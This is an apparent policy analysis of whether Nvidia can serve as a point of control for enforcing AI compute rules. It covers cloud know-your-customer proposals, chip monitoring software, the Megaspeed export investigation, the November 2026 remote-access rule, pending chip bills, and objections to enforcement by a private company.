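Researchers first proposed enforcing rules on AI computing through cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make clouds check who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The government would set a threshold of computing power that covers the most advanced AI development and spares other developers. Clouds would keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would also need experts within the government and support from other countries.

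Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that cloud companies could help with security, keep records, verify information for regulators and enforce rules. Verification could cover a customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of computing power used. Cloud companies are well placed for this because they bill the customers and can switch off the machines.

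Later proposals focus instead on chipmakers, which are fewer but further from the user. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry, modelled on international inspections of nuclear material, to which chipmakers would report how many chips they produce, what the chips can do and who buys them. The registry would show where chips went but not how they were used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers checks built into the chips themselves and argues that the main obstacle is persuading companies such as Nvidia to take part, not the technology. Researchers seem to have paid less attention to marketplaces and routing platforms such as Lepton.

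Some doubt that any intermediary can enforce rules on AI computing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, one author argues that efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made control through intermediaries partly obsolete. People can run these models in many places besides a few large clouds. The review concludes that rules for intermediaries are necessary but insufficient. Enforcement is harder for inference than for training, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs in one place for weeks, while misusing a finished model may take only a few.

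### Six tests for a point of control

A point of control is a place in the supply chain where one actor can observe use, refuse it and make the refusal stick. Six questions help to judge whether Nvidia is one:

- Coverage: how much of the relevant computing power does it reach?
- Visibility: can it tell who uses the chips, and for what?
- Authority: what can it refuse, and to whom?
- Evasion: how hard is it for a refused customer to go elsewhere?
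- Incentive: does it gain or lose by enforcing the rule?
- Legal duty: does the law require it to act?

The answers differ for each of the four ways in which Nvidia deals with neoclouds.

| Test | Chip supply | Financing | Partner status | Lepton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most neocloud GPUs | Companies that Nvidia backs | Members of the program | Probably under 1 percent of computing power |
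| Visibility | Buyers, and reportedly neoclouds' customer lists | Probably totals for capacity and revenue | Location, if partners must run monitoring software | Accounts, machines and some job information |
| Authority | Future chips | Future support, and conditions on new deals | The label and its benefits | Access to the platform |
| Evasion | Hard for large clusters, easier for small ones | Possible with other investors | Easy | Very easy |
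| Incentive | Mixed, weaker in a glut | Often against enforcement | Mixed | Weak |
| Legal duty | Yes, under export rules | No duty to set conditions | No duty to expel members | No special duty |

### Chip supply

Supplying chips passes more of the tests than any of Nvidia's other activities. A neocloud can borrow from another lender or reach customers through another website, but few could replace Nvidia's GPUs. The main chips that rules enforced this way would not cover are AMD's and those that Google and Amazon design themselves.

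Nvidia used to learn little about a neocloud's customers when it sold the chips, but this may be changing. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

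A list like this would help Nvidia enforce rules about who may rent GPUs, but it describes the customers a neocloud expects, and they can change after the chips arrive. The list may also omit the actual user if a customer is a hyperscaler or broker that rents the capacity to someone else.

The bigger weakness is that Nvidia can refuse only chips it hasn't delivered yet. Suppose a neocloud owns 20,000 GPUs and wants 10,000 more. If Nvidia turns down the order, the neocloud ends up a third smaller than it planned, but a customer that already rents 5,000 of its GPUs can keep using them for years. The threat of a refusal may still persuade the neocloud to drop that customer, because it needs new chips to compete. The threat matters less to a neocloud that is about to go out of business or that exists only to serve one forbidden customer.

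Contracts could extend Nvidia's control somewhat. The Information also reports that Nvidia can take chips back if the data center meant for them falls behind schedule. A similar clause might let Nvidia take back delivered chips from neoclouds that break export rules, although a lender with a claim on those chips would probably object. Nvidia could also withhold spare parts, which would slowly reduce a cluster's capacity as components failed.

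### Financing and partner status

Nvidia financially backs fewer clouds than it supplies with chips, but that backing gives it a good opportunity to set conditions. Nvidia got a near-exclusive site for its own systems in return for its Ohio guarantees, and it could similarly ask neoclouds to check their customers before it signs a deal.

Financing also gives Nvidia a reason not to enforce. Suppose it has promised to rent any capacity that a neocloud can't sell, at $2.00 per GPU-hour, and a customer with 5,000 GPUs turns out to be breaking the rules. If the neocloud cuts the customer off and finds no replacement, Nvidia owes

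5,000 × 8,760 × $2.00 = $88 million a year.

During a shortage another customer would probably take the machines within weeks. In a glut, Nvidia could end up paying for its own vigilance.

Partner status is easier to withdraw, but losing it does a cloud less harm, because the cloud can rent out Nvidia GPUs without it. Nvidia has still begun using the status for enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that clouds in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

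On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it had advertised as "opt-in" a year earlier. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. That is roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing power if they are H100s, and somewhat more if they are newer chips. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group cited in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

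A location accurate to within twenty miles is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. It is harder to decide what to do if a server stops reporting, because a smuggler would have to disconnect it, but so would an engineer repairing it. If 1 percent of 100,000 GPUs were offline on an ordinary day, Nvidia would have 1,000 to account for, most of them offline for innocent reasons. Nvidia also checks some sites in person after delivery, and the software could at least help it choose which ones to visit.

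Location checks also don't prevent remote use. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. To enforce a rule against this, someone has to identify the customer.

### How much computing power does Lepton cover?

Lepton's size is not public, but 50,000 GPUs is a generous assumption, given the "tens of thousands" that Nvidia mentioned at launch. If they were all H100s, Lepton's share of the 20 million H100-equivalents estimated for May 2026 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* would be

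50,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.25 percent.

If the GPUs were instead as powerful as CoreWeave's average GPU at the end of 2025, about 1.6 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, the share would be 0.4 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the world's stock of chips has grown since May and customers may have connected far fewer GPUs.

Lepton would cover a slightly larger share if the rules targeted only neoclouds. If Nvidia chips provide 60 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and neoclouds own between a sixth and three tenths of that Nvidia computing power, neoclouds would have the equivalent of 2 to 3.6 million H100s. Lepton would cover between 1 and 4 percent of those. To reach even 10 percent of the world's computing power, it would need the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

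If a government required Nvidia to check every Lepton customer, the checks would mostly inconvenience honest customers, because anyone with something to hide could use the same machines without going through Lepton.

### Renting outside Lepton

Most GPU rental is by direct contract between a customer and a cloud provider. The provider knows its customer well because it needs to be sure of getting paid. A government could get what it knows about the customer from the provider without involving Nvidia.

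Brokers and resellers make the chain longer. A neocloud may know only the company that signed the contract, while that company's customer uses the GPUs. Each company can check its direct customer, but none of them necessarily sees the whole chain.

On peer marketplaces, the operator has an account and a payment record for each customer, but the machines' owners often know little about who is using their GPUs or for what. The machines are usually too few and too scattered to train a large model, so regulators concerned mainly with large training runs could give these marketplaces a low priority. The marketplaces matter more for rules about misuse, because a small group of criminals can misuse AI without a cluster.

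Rules for clouds and marketplaces would cover all three channels better than rules for Lepton. Nvidia could help by refusing to supply clouds that don't check their customers, but the clouds would still have to do most of the checking.

### What Nvidia missed at Megaspeed

Export controls are the best available test of whether Nvidia can enforce rules, because the law already requires it to follow them. The most important case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and Nvidia Cloud Partner. US officials began investigating it in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025 with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible violations. The investigation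 does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and US authorities give the same date. Nvidia has since sent some parts and replacements with the Commerce Department's permission. Yet new Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed after the sales stopped. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chips could have come from a server maker or reseller that had bought them before the ban.

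Nvidia's checks had problems too. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had inspected Megaspeed's inventory and found everything where it should be. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. It had also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

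Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that it was 50,000 too low, a gap as large as the entire Lepton fleet assumed above. This may have been an honest mistake, since server makers handle many of the sales. Huang blamed a multi-tiered supply chain for smuggling when he testified in the Senate on December 3 (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). But if Nvidia can't count the chips that reached a customer under investigation, it probably knows even less about customers that nobody has asked about.

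Nvidia did not use all its authority, either. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, 17 months after the sales ban. Nvidia says it asked the US government in 2025 whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. The government was already investigating Megaspeed at that time, so it evidently had doubts. A clearer legal duty might have led Nvidia and the government to act sooner.

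### The new rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced GPU could often rent one in another country. The US Commerce Department closed most of this gap on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

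Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's top speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s.

That much capacity rents for about $20 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour. It is far too little to train a leading model but plenty for a start-up. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

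The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license even if the original export was legal. Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

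This comes close to what Egan and Heim proposed but has a narrower purpose. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate who owns their customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so Nvidia can't protect itself by not asking. The government gets two sets of checks, one by the cloud and one by its supplier, and can threaten the cloud's chip supply if the cloud cheats.

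The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American hyperscaler building in Malaysia may therefore get its chips sooner than a local neocloud, which could concentrate the rental market there.

### The bills in Congress

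The Commerce Department can change its own rule, so some lawmakers want to put similar limits into law. In early December 2026, three bills were close to being added to the annual defense bill after Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. None of the three bills is law yet.

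The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks added to the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it includes language on remote access. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment.

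Enforcement through Nvidia would depend largely on how the government implemented the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections of data centers, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips. Statements cost little but would have done little about Megaspeed, where the statements were the problem. Signals are harder to fake and would cover many more sites than inspectors could visit.

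Congress passes the defense bill every year, which improves the chances of anything attached to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He supports stricter rules, and he gave the estimate after Scott's committee had called Huang to testify, when political pressure on Nvidia was unusually strong.

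### What Nvidia wants

Nvidia opposed most limits on its exports until recently. In January 2025 it called the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule "sweeping overreach" (Fortune, 2025). Later that year it lobbied successfully against a chip measure in the defense bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act as "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

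Nvidia changed its public position in November 2026 and now says it will apply the remote access rule worldwide. It also wants Congress to make the rule law and is appointing a compliance chief who will report to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Three days after these announcements, Huang admitted in Senate testimony that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the law (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

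Nvidia may have changed its mind, but it has other reasons to support the rule. A single federal law is easier to plan for than rules that change with each administration. Nvidia also gives up little for now. Its sales of less advanced chips in China came to $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. While chips are scarce, if it withholds a chip from one cloud, it can sell that chip to another.

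In a glut, Nvidia's conflict of interest would be much stronger. If it rejected an order as large as Megaspeed's November imports, it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, while everyone would share the benefit to national security, so it might ask fewer questions. Regulators could counter this with large fines, random inspections and a requirement that server makers report their sales independently.

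The conflict of interest can also be personal. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, and Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation. Whatever the investigation finds, a public official deciding on a company's license would normally have to disclose such a relationship and step aside, and apparently nothing comparable happened at Nvidia.

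### Objections to private enforcement

Even if Nvidia were honest and well informed, it might be the wrong company for this job. If the government denies a cloud company an export license, the company can learn why and appeal. Nvidia can put the same company at the back of the queue without giving a reason, and the company may never know whether it looked suspicious, bought AMD chips or was unlucky. A supplier that can be fined for a bad sale but not for refusing a good one will also tend to refuse too often.

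Some partners already worry about this. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He said honest customers who had passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He still supports the aim, and would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get chips.

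A law could reduce the problem by listing the grounds on which Nvidia may refuse a customer, and by giving refused customers a written reason and a right to appeal to a public agency. It could also bar Nvidia's sales staff from seeing the customer lists that the company collects for compliance. Without that restriction, a security measure would give Nvidia the very information about neoclouds' business that competition authorities worry about it having.

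Foreign governments may object to the arrangement even if it is fair. Nvidia requires monitoring only of neoclouds outside the United States, and the software can support US government audits. A European neocloud would have to send data about its machines to an American company, and might reasonably worry that the US government could ask for more later. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors. Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch, but buyers would be less willing to believe it if the law required Nvidia to control how the chips are used.

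Nvidia can answer part of this by keeping the monitoring program's source code public and limiting what it collects. An international registry would go further, because no single country would hold all the information. But it would take years to negotiate, and the United States has little reason to share control while American companies design most advanced chips. For now, foreign clouds will probably accept the monitoring because they need the chips. If Chinese or other suppliers catch up, strict enforcement could push some foreign clouds to switch.

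Relying on one company also means one mistake can affect the whole system. If Nvidia's count is wrong, as it was with Megaspeed, the government may have no other figures to compare it with. If hackers broke into Nvidia's records, they could learn where a large share of the world's AI chips are and who rents them. A government can limit this risk by requiring clouds and server manufacturers to keep separate records, as the remote access rule partly does, and by sending its own inspectors.

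The government also has a conflict of interest much like Nvidia's, because it can earn money from the sales it is supposed to control. In 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. This is a good reason to give Congress or an independent auditor access to the same records.
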